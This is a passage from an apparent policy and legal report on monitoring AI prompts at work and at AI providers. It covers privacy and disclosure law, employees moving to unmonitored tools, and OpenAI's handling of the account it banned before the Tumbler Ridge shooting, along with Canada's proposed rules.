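The company still has to do most of the preparation because the filter reads every prompt. The change matters most in Berlin, where the project's legality may depend on it. In New York, the main benefit is that the company would have far less to search and hand over if someone sued.

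Many of the 3,520 stored prompts will be false alarms, and the company should delete those once a reviewer has cleared them. It could also have the filter block card numbers without recording who typed them, and keep names only for more serious alerts.

If the company keeps no unflagged prompts, it can't sample them for missed cases and must rely on planted test prompts. If it later has documented grounds to suspect one employee of a crime, German law lets it investigate that person more extensively, but not everyone around her.

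### On whose behalf the provider scans

European law treats an AI provider differently depending on why it is reading a prompt. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a company buys managed accounts, it is normally the controller and the provider is its processor. For a personal account, the provider is the controller.

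A provider that scans a customer's prompts for violations of its own usage policy, and decides by itself whom to ban, seems to be choosing the purpose of the processing. The GDPR treats a processor that chooses the purpose as a controller for that processing. The provider would then need its own legal basis and would have to explain the processing to the employees. However, a provider can argue that the customer agreed to the checks in the contract, and that this makes them part of the customer's instructions.

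Whether the provider acts as a processor or a controller probably depends on the arrangement. The provider looks more like a processor when the customer holds the records and reviews the flags, as in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It is harder to argue that OpenAI is only following the customer's instructions when it imposes Safety Retention and its staff read the conversations. A European employer should ask which role the provider claims for abuse monitoring, because handing staff data to another controller needs its own justification.

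In the United States, the provider relies mainly on its terms of service. The wiretapping law is less of an obstacle for the provider than for an employer's filter, because a prompt is arguably addressed to the provider, and a party to a communication can lawfully read it.

The EU's Digital Services Act also has rules for hosting services, which store what users give them. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service for prompts because users expect to return to their old conversations. A hosting service must normally give users reasons when it suspends their accounts for breaking its terms. It must also tell the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act doesn't let EU countries force a hosting service to monitor everything users store, so the provider decides how much to monitor. Anthropic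 publishes reports under the Act but says they cover only certain features of Claude's consumer service.

### What a provider can disclose

The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing the contents. It isn't settled whether the Act covers AI chats. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, examined a federal agent's affidavit that treated ChatGPT prompts as covered. The affidavit cited three provisions in a row without making clear what kind of service ChatGPT was. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel whose lawyers thought the Act probably covers many chatbots.

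The Act may not protect conversations with AI. It protects messages held by a remote computing service only if the company isn't authorised to access them for purposes beyond storage and processing, so a provider that reads prompts to improve its models or enforce its policies might not qualify. It might still qualify as a communication service, but a court would have to decide whether someone who writes to Claude is communicating through Anthropic or with it. If Anthropic is the recipient, it could perhaps consent to its own disclosures, which would leave the user with little protection. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, leave this question open and use the Act only as a benchmark for judging what companies ought to do.

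If the Act does apply, the provider can give the police a conversation they haven't asked for only if an exception applies. One exception, as worded in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, allows disclosure to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it without delay. The person in danger doesn't have to be the user. Disclosure under this exception is optional, so each provider sets its own policy on when to call the police.

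A planned shooting would fit this exception. The employee's request for a fake bank text message wouldn't, because losing money isn't a physical injury. Another exception covers messages that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime. It seems a poor fit for a provider that built a classifier to find such messages. A third allows disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property. This might cover disclosures about someone who is attacking the provider, but it is harder to justify when the victims are strangers.

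The provider may also have the user's consent, if its terms of service say clearly enough that it can report crimes. Otherwise the police can get a warrant, which the provider has to obey. Legal Tech Monitor's *Surprise Surprise* (2026) reminds lawyers that their clients' chats can be obtained with a warrant.

The Act generally lets a provider give private parties records that don't reveal what a message said, so a provider can publish an attacker's network addresses more easily than his prompts. Warning a victim falls between the two, because a warning like "someone is attacking your VPN" may reveal the substance of a conversation even if it quotes nothing.

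### Apparent child abuse material

US providers must report one kind of misuse, the sexual exploitation of children. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting Requirements of Providers* (2026), a company that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to law enforcement. The duty also covers child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors. If the facts suggest only that someone may be planning an offence involving such material, the company may report it but doesn't have to.

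A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the maximum is $1 million for larger providers and $850,000 for smaller ones.

The statute doesn't require providers to search for such material, which helps prosecutors. If the government ordered companies to scan, a defendant could argue that they were acting as its agents and had searched his files without a warrant. But a provider that never searches rarely has anything to report. Anthropic does search, and in the first half of 2026 it filed 193 reports about grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child, in addition to its reports of images.

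After reporting, the provider must preserve the material for a year, up from 90 days before the U.S. Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024). This requirement helps explain why OpenAI keeps suspected images even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), since a provider can't preserve images it has already deleted.

An employer that finds such an image in its prompt logs usually isn't the kind of service that the reporting duty covers, but possessing or forwarding the image can be a crime. Security staff should restrict access to it, keep it out of internal tickets, and call the police or a lawyer.

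### Stored prompts in court

A court can order a provider to keep conversations it had promised to delete. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search the output for copies of their articles. The order covered consumer accounts, including chats that users had chosen to delete, and API customers, except those with zero data retention (ZDR). It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

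OpenAI no longer had to save new conversations after 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Most people whose conversations were in the sample had nothing to do with the case. Removing names helps, but someone who describes an unusual illness and a small town may still be recognisable.

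OpenAI was the defendant there. People in an unrelated lawsuit would find it harder to get chats from a provider, because services covered by the SCA generally can't disclose contents to them, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. They would normally ask the user or her employer instead. An employer that stores every prompt therefore accumulates a lot of evidence that its opponents can request, and it can't delete the relevant parts once it expects a lawsuit.

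Two rulings from February 2026 reached different conclusions about whether a person can keep AI chats about a legal dispute from the other side. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant had used Claude to prepare material about his defence and later sent it to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' inputs and disclose them to others, including the government. The separate protection for material prepared for litigation didn't apply either, because the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude.

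In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Warner hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, and held that using it didn't waive the protection for litigation material. The decision conflicts less with the one in Heppner's case than it seems to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers and worked without their direction. Neither ruling binds other courts.

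The lawyer defending a man accused of hacking is in a stronger position than Heppner was, because she is doing the legal work herself, under a business contract that presumably promises confidentiality. Her client should be more careful, because if he asks a consumer chatbot how to explain the malware on his laptop, prosecutors might get to read the question. His employer might too, if he asks on a work laptop and has signed a clear monitoring policy.

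### People named in prompts

Employees receive notice of monitoring, and in Europe they have a right to have it kept proportionate. Users accept a provider's terms, and in Europe platform rules give them some further protection. The 300 customers in the account manager's pasted spreadsheet agreed to neither the monitoring nor the terms. As Cheon and colleagues point out, the people a user writes about also become subjects of the information, even though they aren't part of the conversation.

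US wiretapping law gives very little protection to customers whose account numbers appear in somebody else's prompt. It allows interception if one party to the communication consents. The U.S. Code also defines an "aggrieved person" as someone who took part in the intercepted communication or was the target of the interception, so these customers do not qualify. They may have rights under a state privacy law or a contract with the company that leaked their data, but they would first have to find out about the leak.

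The GDPR gives her more rights, at least formally. She can ask the company what data it holds about her, and a controller that gets her data from someone else must normally tell her. It is exempt if telling her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a provider that receives millions of names a day would surely argue that the effort is disproportionate. The provider may not even know who she is, since a first name and a diagnosis can be enough for her neighbours to recognise her but not for OpenAI to find her address.

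Monitoring can protect a customer whose details are in a spreadsheet that an employee pastes into a prompt, for example by blocking the prompt before it leaves the laptop. But if the prompt goes through and both the employer and the provider flag it, her details may end up in the employer's log and the provider's abuse monitoring log as well as the original chat. An employer can avoid some of this copying by recording that a prompt contained 300 customer records without saving the records.

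## Anticipating movement to unmonitored tools

Many privacy laws require employers that read their staff's prompts to disclose it, but this disclosure also shows staff which tools to avoid. Moving to a less monitored tool in response is called displacement. When an employee switches to a personal account, her employer usually can't record her prompts, but the provider still receives them. When a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, the provider can't record his prompts either.

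OpenAI may keep more of the employee's prompts after she switches to a consumer account. If her bank had zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI deleted most of her prompts after answering them, but consumer accounts don't get ZDR. But OpenAI may no longer know that she works for the bank, and if so, it can't alert the bank's security team.

| Where the user goes | What the employer can read | What the original provider can read |
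|---|---|---|
| Personal account with the same provider, on a work laptop | Prompts, if it monitors the browser or decrypts traffic | Prompts |
| Personal account with the same provider, on her own phone | Nothing | Prompts |
| Another provider | Depends on the device | Nothing, but the new provider can read the prompts |
| Resold access to the same provider | Depends on the device | Prompts, under someone else's name |
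| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Nothing | Nothing |

### How many employees use personal accounts

The available figures come from network records, browser records and a survey. Netskope (2026), which sells network filters and DLP software, counted the people using AI in some of its customers' traffic. LayerX, which sells browser security controls, counted conversations in the browser for its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026). The University of Melbourne and KPMG, which sells consulting services, surveyed employees for *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* gives the number of workers surveyed.

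| | Netskope | LayerX | University of Melbourne and KPMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Some of its customers, number not stated | Not stated | More than 32,000 workers in 47 countries |
| Measure | Share of AI users | Share of AI conversations | "How do you access AI tools used for work?" |
| Result | 30% used only personal apps, 14% used both personal and managed ones, and 56% used only managed ones | 47% took place under personal identities | 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and 18% paid for public tools |

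These results are compatible because they measure different things. If an employee has 40 conversations a week with the company's Copilot and one with her own ChatGPT account, Netskope counts her as a user of both. LayerX counts one personal conversation out of 41, and in the survey she would tick two boxes.

LayerX's figure excludes conversations under a corporate identity that used a personal licence, for example because an employee had signed up for a consumer plan with her work email address. These made up about 14% of conversations under a corporate identity, and counting them as unmanaged raises the total to about 55%. Personal identities were also much more common with some tools than others, accounting for 62% of ChatGPT conversations but only 9% of those with Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) also reports that nearly half of workplace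 conversations use personal accounts, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Gomez was writing for Akamai, which has acquired LayerX.

Personal use seems to have fallen a lot before levelling off. In an earlier report, Netskope found that the share of AI users with personal apps dropped from 78% to 47% in the year to October 2025, while the share with managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. According to the newer report, the decline ended around March 2026 and personal use has risen slightly since. More people have also been using both. In Netskope's European figures, reported in Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*, this group grew from 7% to 15%, so buying company accounts evidently doesn't persuade everyone to give up their own.

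Vendors' records can't include phone use on mobile networks, so they may understate personal use. They may also overstate the problem, since an employee who plans a holiday with her own ChatGPT account at lunch isn't necessarily breaking any rule. The survey can cover phones, but it relies on people's memory and honesty, and some employers allow free public tools. It is also fairly old, since its fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. That was before much of the shift that Netskope measured.

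### Why these figures don't show that monitoring causes displacement

Many employees with personal AI accounts did not move to them from a monitored tool. Netskope says nearly all the workplace AI traffic it saw in 2023 came from personal accounts, because staff had started using ChatGPT before their employers offered an alternative. Personal use then fell as employers added more controls. If the controls were pushing employees to unmonitored tools, personal use should have risen, although Netskope would not have seen anyone who switched to a phone.

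Almost half of the surveyed employees who use AI at work said they had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool. This kind of behaviour was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

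That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The percentages cover only employees who use AI, so they leave out people who obey a ban. If 20 out of 100 employees ignore a ban and 67% of them misuse AI, about 13 people misuse it. If 60 out of 100 use AI at a firm with no policy and 33% of them misuse it, about 20 do. The ban would then have reduced misuse even though the survey percentage doubled. Employers may also introduce bans because staff have already leaked something.

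To show that monitoring caused displacement, a researcher would need to follow people before and after it began and compare them with similar people whose employer changed nothing.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A sudden ban in Italy allowed roughly this kind of comparison. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Two economists at Monash University compared Italy with other European countries that had no ban.

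*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) contains the best-known result. It examined more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. This figure refers only to the chance that a user published a software release, among users who listed an organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of these users published one on a typical day. The other measures of output showed no significant change.

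Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of more than 36,000 users with a very different main result. After Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, perhaps because they had been spending time fixing its mistakes. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced users' output, although they closed fewer reported problems over the first four working days. The new paper reports that data on releases still support the old result, but releases are no longer its main measure. Employers therefore can't rely on the Italian ban as proof that blocking a chatbot halves productivity.

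Both versions report the same evidence on circumvention. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day after it started, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 percentage points above that estimate on Google's relative scale, and it averaged 21 points above over the working week. The number of people using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's address, rose by about 9%. These entry points are harder for websites to block. Ordinary Tor use barely changed.

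This is fairly good evidence that blocking a popular tool makes some people look for a way around it within days. It doesn't show how many succeeded, or whether they wanted ChatGPT for work. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people may have used them mainly at home. If an employer blocks a tool, staff might likewise move to devices the employer can't monitor.

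The ban also differed from workplace monitoring because it cut off Italians' access to ChatGPT, whereas monitored employees can keep using it if they accept that someone may read their prompts. Anyone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still sending prompts to OpenAI, but the prompts appeared to come from another country.

### How people react to monitoring

Experiments on monitoring in general give more direct evidence about motive. In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) first found in a survey that monitored employees were more likely to break workplace rules, for example by stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. This could simply mean that employers monitor staff who break rules. The researchers therefore asked 200 US employees to complete some tasks, told half of them they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those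 told they were being watched cheated more.

This seems to be because monitoring made people feel less responsible for their behaviour. Starling Trust, summarising the research, adds that the effect was weaker among employees who felt their employer treated them fairly. An employer introducing AI monitoring could apply this finding by explaining what it reads and letting staff challenge mistakes. But the experiment tested people on a short task rather than in a job, and it didn't offer anyone a second, unmonitored tool.

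*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment closer to displacement, because it measured behaviour that nobody was monitoring. Researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored their mistakes. Accuracy improved only when the penalties were harsh, but the students became much less punctual whatever the penalties were. About 10% of participants stole, and monitoring did not change that rate. The punctuality result suggests that people may put less effort into whatever isn't checked, but the theft result is a reason not to assume that they will also become more dishonest.

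Employees also differ in how they react to monitoring. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* discusses a field experiment with 768 employees of a US telemarketing company, and warns that monitoring may weed out dishonest workers while damaging the morale of others. An employer that measures only the average reaction could miss both effects.

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless or inappropriate AI use, with a moderate correlation of 0.31. If monitoring adds to the strain, it might encourage some of the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. But the survey didn't test this, and the correlation may only reflect overworked people taking more shortcuts.

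Rivera Jimenez, Marabelli and Proudfoot (2025) interviewed 50 people during a pilot project at one private organisation for *Workplace Surveillance in the Age of Generative AI Platforms*, the research most specific to AI monitoring. They asked how employees perceive and deal with the possibility of surveillance through workplace AI. They argue that such surveillance involves more than a manager and a worker, because employees see the AI platform as a third participant. Interviews are a good way to discover worries and coping strategies that don't appear in logs, but they can't show how common a reaction is or whether the people who described it really changed tools.

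There is good evidence that people try to get around blocks, and some evidence that monitoring can encourage rule-breaking. It is still unknown how many employees leave a company's AI tool because of monitoring.

### Where malicious users go

A malicious user who wants to avoid one provider's monitoring can open an account with another. The new provider can run its own monitors, but it starts without the history that might have made the user's requests look suspicious. Buying resold access or running an open-weight model can hide more from providers.

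*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an investigation by Okta, a login security company, into resellers of AI access. Some resellers charge 70% to 90% below the normal price. They get access by hijacking other people's accounts or by registering large numbers of fake ones to collect free credits. One set of stolen data, released in August 2026, came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of still-valid session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one may not need a password or a second login step.

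Many buyers probably aren't criminals. Some want a cheaper service, and Okta thinks it highly probable that people in China use such methods to reach models that aren't available there. The sellers' websites can look professional enough that customers don't realise they are breaking the provider's terms. An employee trying to save money could therefore send company data through a reseller, who might be able to read it.

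When the reseller actually passes requests to the advertised model, the provider can still check each prompt and response, but comparing requests over time becomes much harder. One reseller that Okta examined had nearly 900 active users. If such a service sends each request through whichever account has credit left, it scatters one attacker's prompts across many accounts and mixes them with other people's. The provider might ban an account without learning who was behind the attack. Kirk warns that stolen access makes malicious activity much harder to trace.

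This market doesn't show that monitoring drives attackers away from the big providers, because resold access is also cheap. In the clearest case described earlier, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote about using local models after ChatGPT had refused to help, but he may have planned to use them anyway.

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in monitoring. When an attacker runs one on his own hardware, no provider can log a prompt, attach a probe or ban an account. The best chance of detecting him is then on the victim's network. He may still have to pay for the hardware and accept a less capable model, so monitoring that pushes him to an open-weight model could make his work harder even if it doesn't stop him.

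Local models are also common in ordinary workplaces. Netskope found that 41% of organisations use Ollama, free software for downloading and running models. Much of this use may be approved, and it helps keep data confidential because prompts stay on the company's computer instead of going to an AI company. But if an employee uses a local model to write scam messages, no AI provider can detect it, and only software on the computer could record the prompts.

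### Blocking, warning or offering an approved tool

Blocking makes most sense for a tool that nobody needs for work, or for data that would do serious damage if it leaked. Netskope's earlier study reported that 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps, and that the average organisation was actively blocking ten. The number of apps Netskope tracked had grown fivefold in a year, but the average number in use at an organisation had risen only from six to eight. This is evidence that blocks work on the traffic Netskope can see. It doesn't establish Netskope's broader claim that blocks are very effective, because the figures can't distinguish an employee who gave up from one who moved to her phone.

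LayerX argues that blocking AI outright is no longer practical and recommends real-time controls, which it sells. It also recommends blocking personal accounts, so its advice is to block selectively. That seems sensible, but an employer that blocks personal accounts before providing an alternative gives its staff a strong reason to use AI on their phones.

**Warnings** are less disruptive and suit honest mistakes, which are probably common. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 56% of employees who use AI said they had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. A warning won't stop someone who intends to steal data, and people who see the same message every day will probably stop reading it.

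**An approved tool** keeps more of the work where the employer has records. The earlier calculation for combined layers suggests that this can be as useful as a much better detector. But the tool has to be good enough that people want to use it. Netskope interprets frequent switching between accounts as a sign that company tools still lack features or convenience. An approved tool also costs money and does little to stop a fraudster who prefers not to leave records with his employer.

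Most employers could reasonably provide an approved tool first, then add warnings that link to it, and block only the riskiest apps and data. They should also tell staff what is monitored in the approved tool. Staff who later discover that managers have been reading their prompts may well go back to their own accounts.

### Measuring displacement

An employer can estimate displacement by making a change in one department and leaving a similar department alone for a while. In this invented example, a company blocks personal ChatGPT accounts on one department's work laptops. The figures are prompts per week.

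| | Blocked department, before | Blocked department, after | Other department, before | Other department, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 400 | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Managed accounts | 600 | 720 | 600 | 630 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

AI use in the other department grew by 5%, so without the block, the first department would probably have sent about 420 prompts from personal accounts and 630 from managed ones. The block therefore removed about 400 prompts from personal accounts and added only 90 to managed accounts. Some employees may have stopped using AI for the tasks behind the other 310 prompts, while others may have continued on their phones. A manager who looked only at the 95% drop in prompts from personal accounts would miss this gap and might declare success.

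The company can't distinguish between these explanations using its logs, but it might be able to with an anonymous survey. People may hesitate to admit breaking a rule, so the company could use a list experiment. Half the staff get four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which. The other half get the same list plus "I used AI on my own phone for work last month." If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.2, about 30% of staff probably used their phones. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly 14 percentage points, so this works only for large employers.

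Smaller employers can look for other signs, such as expense claims for AI subscriptions, newly installed software for running local models, or more files going to personal email addresses. None of these proves that staff have moved to unmonitored tools, but an increase only in the department subject to the block would be suspicious. Department totals are enough to show this, so the employer doesn't need to collect names. In Germany, it may still need the works council's agreement.

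The employer should collect several weeks of figures before announcing the change, because some people will change their behaviour as soon as they hear about it. It should also change one thing at a time. If it introduces a block and a better approved tool on the same day, it won't be able to tell which one led people to switch tools.

The company should then repeat the measurements a few months later. In Italy, the surge in VPN searches faded within days, which Kreitmeir and Raschky think is consistent with people having found a way back to ChatGPT. Attempts to get around a company's block could fall for the same reason.

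## Judging whether the layers add up to oversight across society

An employer that catches an employee writing scam messages can dismiss him, which solves the employer's problem. But he can start again the next day on his own phone, so the people he plans to defraud are no safer.

Private monitoring can work as public oversight only if it meets four conditions. Someone must be able to see the misuse. Whoever sees it must have a duty, or at least a reason, to report it outside their organization. The report must reach someone who receives enough other reports to see connections between them. Outsiders must also be able to check the monitoring, because a company that reports no misuse may have found none or may not be looking.

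| | Employer | Network vendor | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Staff on managed accounts and devices | Its customers' decrypted traffic | Everyone who uses its models, but nobody who runs an open-weight model elsewhere |
| Duty or reason to report | Few duties, and a fear of lawsuits and bad publicity | A contract to alert the customer | A legal duty for child abuse material, and otherwise mostly its own policy |
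| Recipient who can connect reports | None for AI misuse in general | The vendor itself, for some traffic patterns | Depends on the misuse |
| Outside checks | Regulators and auditors in some industries | Few independent tests | Few, and the company chooses most of what it publishes |

Child abuse material comes closest to meeting all four conditions. US providers must report it, and the reports go to one national centre that can compare them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests for data from governments. Neither that page nor Anthropic's equivalent gives a figure for how often the company went to the police on its own initiative.

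### Where a finding goes

Most of what an employer finds stays with the employer. If an employee pastes customer records into his own chatbot account, a European employer may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. That duty covers exposed data, so it wouldn't apply if an employee used AI to write scam messages to strangers. His employer could report him to the police or the AI provider, but usually doesn't have to. If two companies dismissed the same man a year apart, probably neither would learn of the other's decision.

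A network vendor sends its alerts to the customer that pays for them. It would need a very good reason to bypass that customer and report to a higher authority, and its contract may forbid doing so.

A provider has more options. It can ban the account, warn the victims, tell the police or share the technical traces with other companies. In one case from Anthropic's September report, an affiliate of ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Each of those organisations could at best have noticed a strange login to its own accounts, but a provider that saw the whole batch could have warned all of them. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners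 "where appropriate", a judgement it makes itself.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

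O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

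Less is certain about what she had written. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". According to a summary by Israel National News, the Wall Street Journal reported that over several days she described scenarios involving gun violence, and that some employees urged the company to contact the Canadian authorities. *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (CP24, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral.

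The magazine Mother Jones later published what it described as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI conversations, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the article, which attributes the ban to her questions about mass-killing scenarios at a famous mall. If that is right, a referral in June 2025 would have identified her to the police but pointed them to a different target from the one she later attacked.

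People also disagree about who made the decision. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, and that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this. He told Bond that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

### Why the threshold excluded her

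OpenAI's threshold for going to the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", 1News (2026) reported after the shooting. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even an investigator who had known in June that she would attack in February might have concluded that the risk wasn't imminent.

A high threshold has a purpose, however. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm that represents victims, notes OpenAI's argument that unannounced police visits could cause a young person "distress". The number of visits could be very large, which gives the argument more weight than it seems to have beside eight deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that ten of the users will go on to attack someone.

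| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 100 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Referrals per future attacker | 25 | 222 |

The looser threshold alerts the police to five more attackers but requires 1,900 more referrals, or 380 for each additional attacker. Most of the other people referred would be novelists, angry teenagers and people with a morbid interest in the news. Some might be mentally ill and react badly to a police visit.

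The police might still want all 2,000 names. They may know whether there are guns in the house or whether a school has already complained, which the provider doesn't, so they could dismiss many referrals without a visit. Or they might lack the staff and leave serious cases waiting behind minor ones. The trade-off is about how a country wants to be policed, so it is odd for a company to settle it with private criteria.

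### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

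That last promise responds to a second failure. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users, but the shooter opened another account and the system missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public.

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary placed the work with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes to the criteria came before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when OpenAI had made them and did not get an answer. If the criteria changed in the autumn, after the June case was closed, reviewing that case again could have led to a referral before the shooting.

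Solomon has said that OpenAI will apply its new standards to old cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when asked. Any provider that lowers its threshold for referring cases should review those it recently declined to refer. This takes little work compared with finding new cases, but it is possible only if the provider still has the conversations.

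Outsiders still can't tell exactly where the new threshold lies. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how trained reviewers assess flagged accounts and send the most worrying ones for deeper investigation using structured criteria. It keeps the words "imminent and credible" but describes the criteria as flexible. A very flexible reading could also create a legal problem in the United States, where the emergency exception for disclosing messages covers only dangers that require disclosure without delay.

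### What Canada has proposed

Canada had not changed its law by early December 2026. The government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) on 10 June. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses and would consider amendments in the new year.

The bill would cover chatbots with more users than a threshold the government has yet to set. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This might help someone who is wavering, but it would do little to stop someone who has already decided, because nobody else would learn of the threat.

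In the version introduced in the Parliament of Canada, the chatbot sections require a provider to describe its criteria, "if any", for telling the police about such a user to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. They do not require the provider to tell the police. It would also have to report how many times it notified the police, which forces it notified and in what circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* likewise describes this as a duty to disclose policies and statistics, not to report threats.

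The rules could become stricter in practice. The Commission would be able to issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. A provider that ignored the guidance would probably have a harder time defending itself after an attack. This is unlikely to happen soon, though. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) notes that the government would first have to set up the Commission, which would then have to publish its draft regulations for comment.

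A count of notifications also wouldn't have revealed the problem at Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI notified nobody in June 2025. To judge a threshold, the regulator needs to examine cases that the provider considered but declined to refer. It could take a random sample of 200 each year and ask specialists to reassess them without knowing the original decision. If the specialists would have referred 20 of the 200, the provider's threshold is either too high or badly applied.

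The bill might allow such an audit. Government of Canada (2026) lists audits and inspections among the Commission's tasks, and Torys adds that the Commission could summon witnesses and demand documents. Providers would have reason to cooperate, since the maximum fine would be 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. Researchers accredited by the Commission could learn much less, because the inventory they could see of the data behind a provider's safety plan would leave out what users and chatbots wrote to each other. Leaving these messages out would protect users' privacy but make it nearly impossible for researchers to estimate how many threats the provider missed.

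Canadian officials have also explored less formal checks. CIPPIC, a legal clinic, describes reported discussions about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model, according to Barrie 360. Testing the model could show how ChatGPT answers a violent prompt, but not how OpenAI's staff decide whom to report.

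So far, journalists and plaintiffs have provided most of the outside scrutiny of the June decision. The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had banned the account. The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police* reports that the province of British Columbia and the local school district have also sued. Lawsuits are a powerful check because they can force a company to hand over internal documents, but these began only after people had died.

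### Sharing between companies

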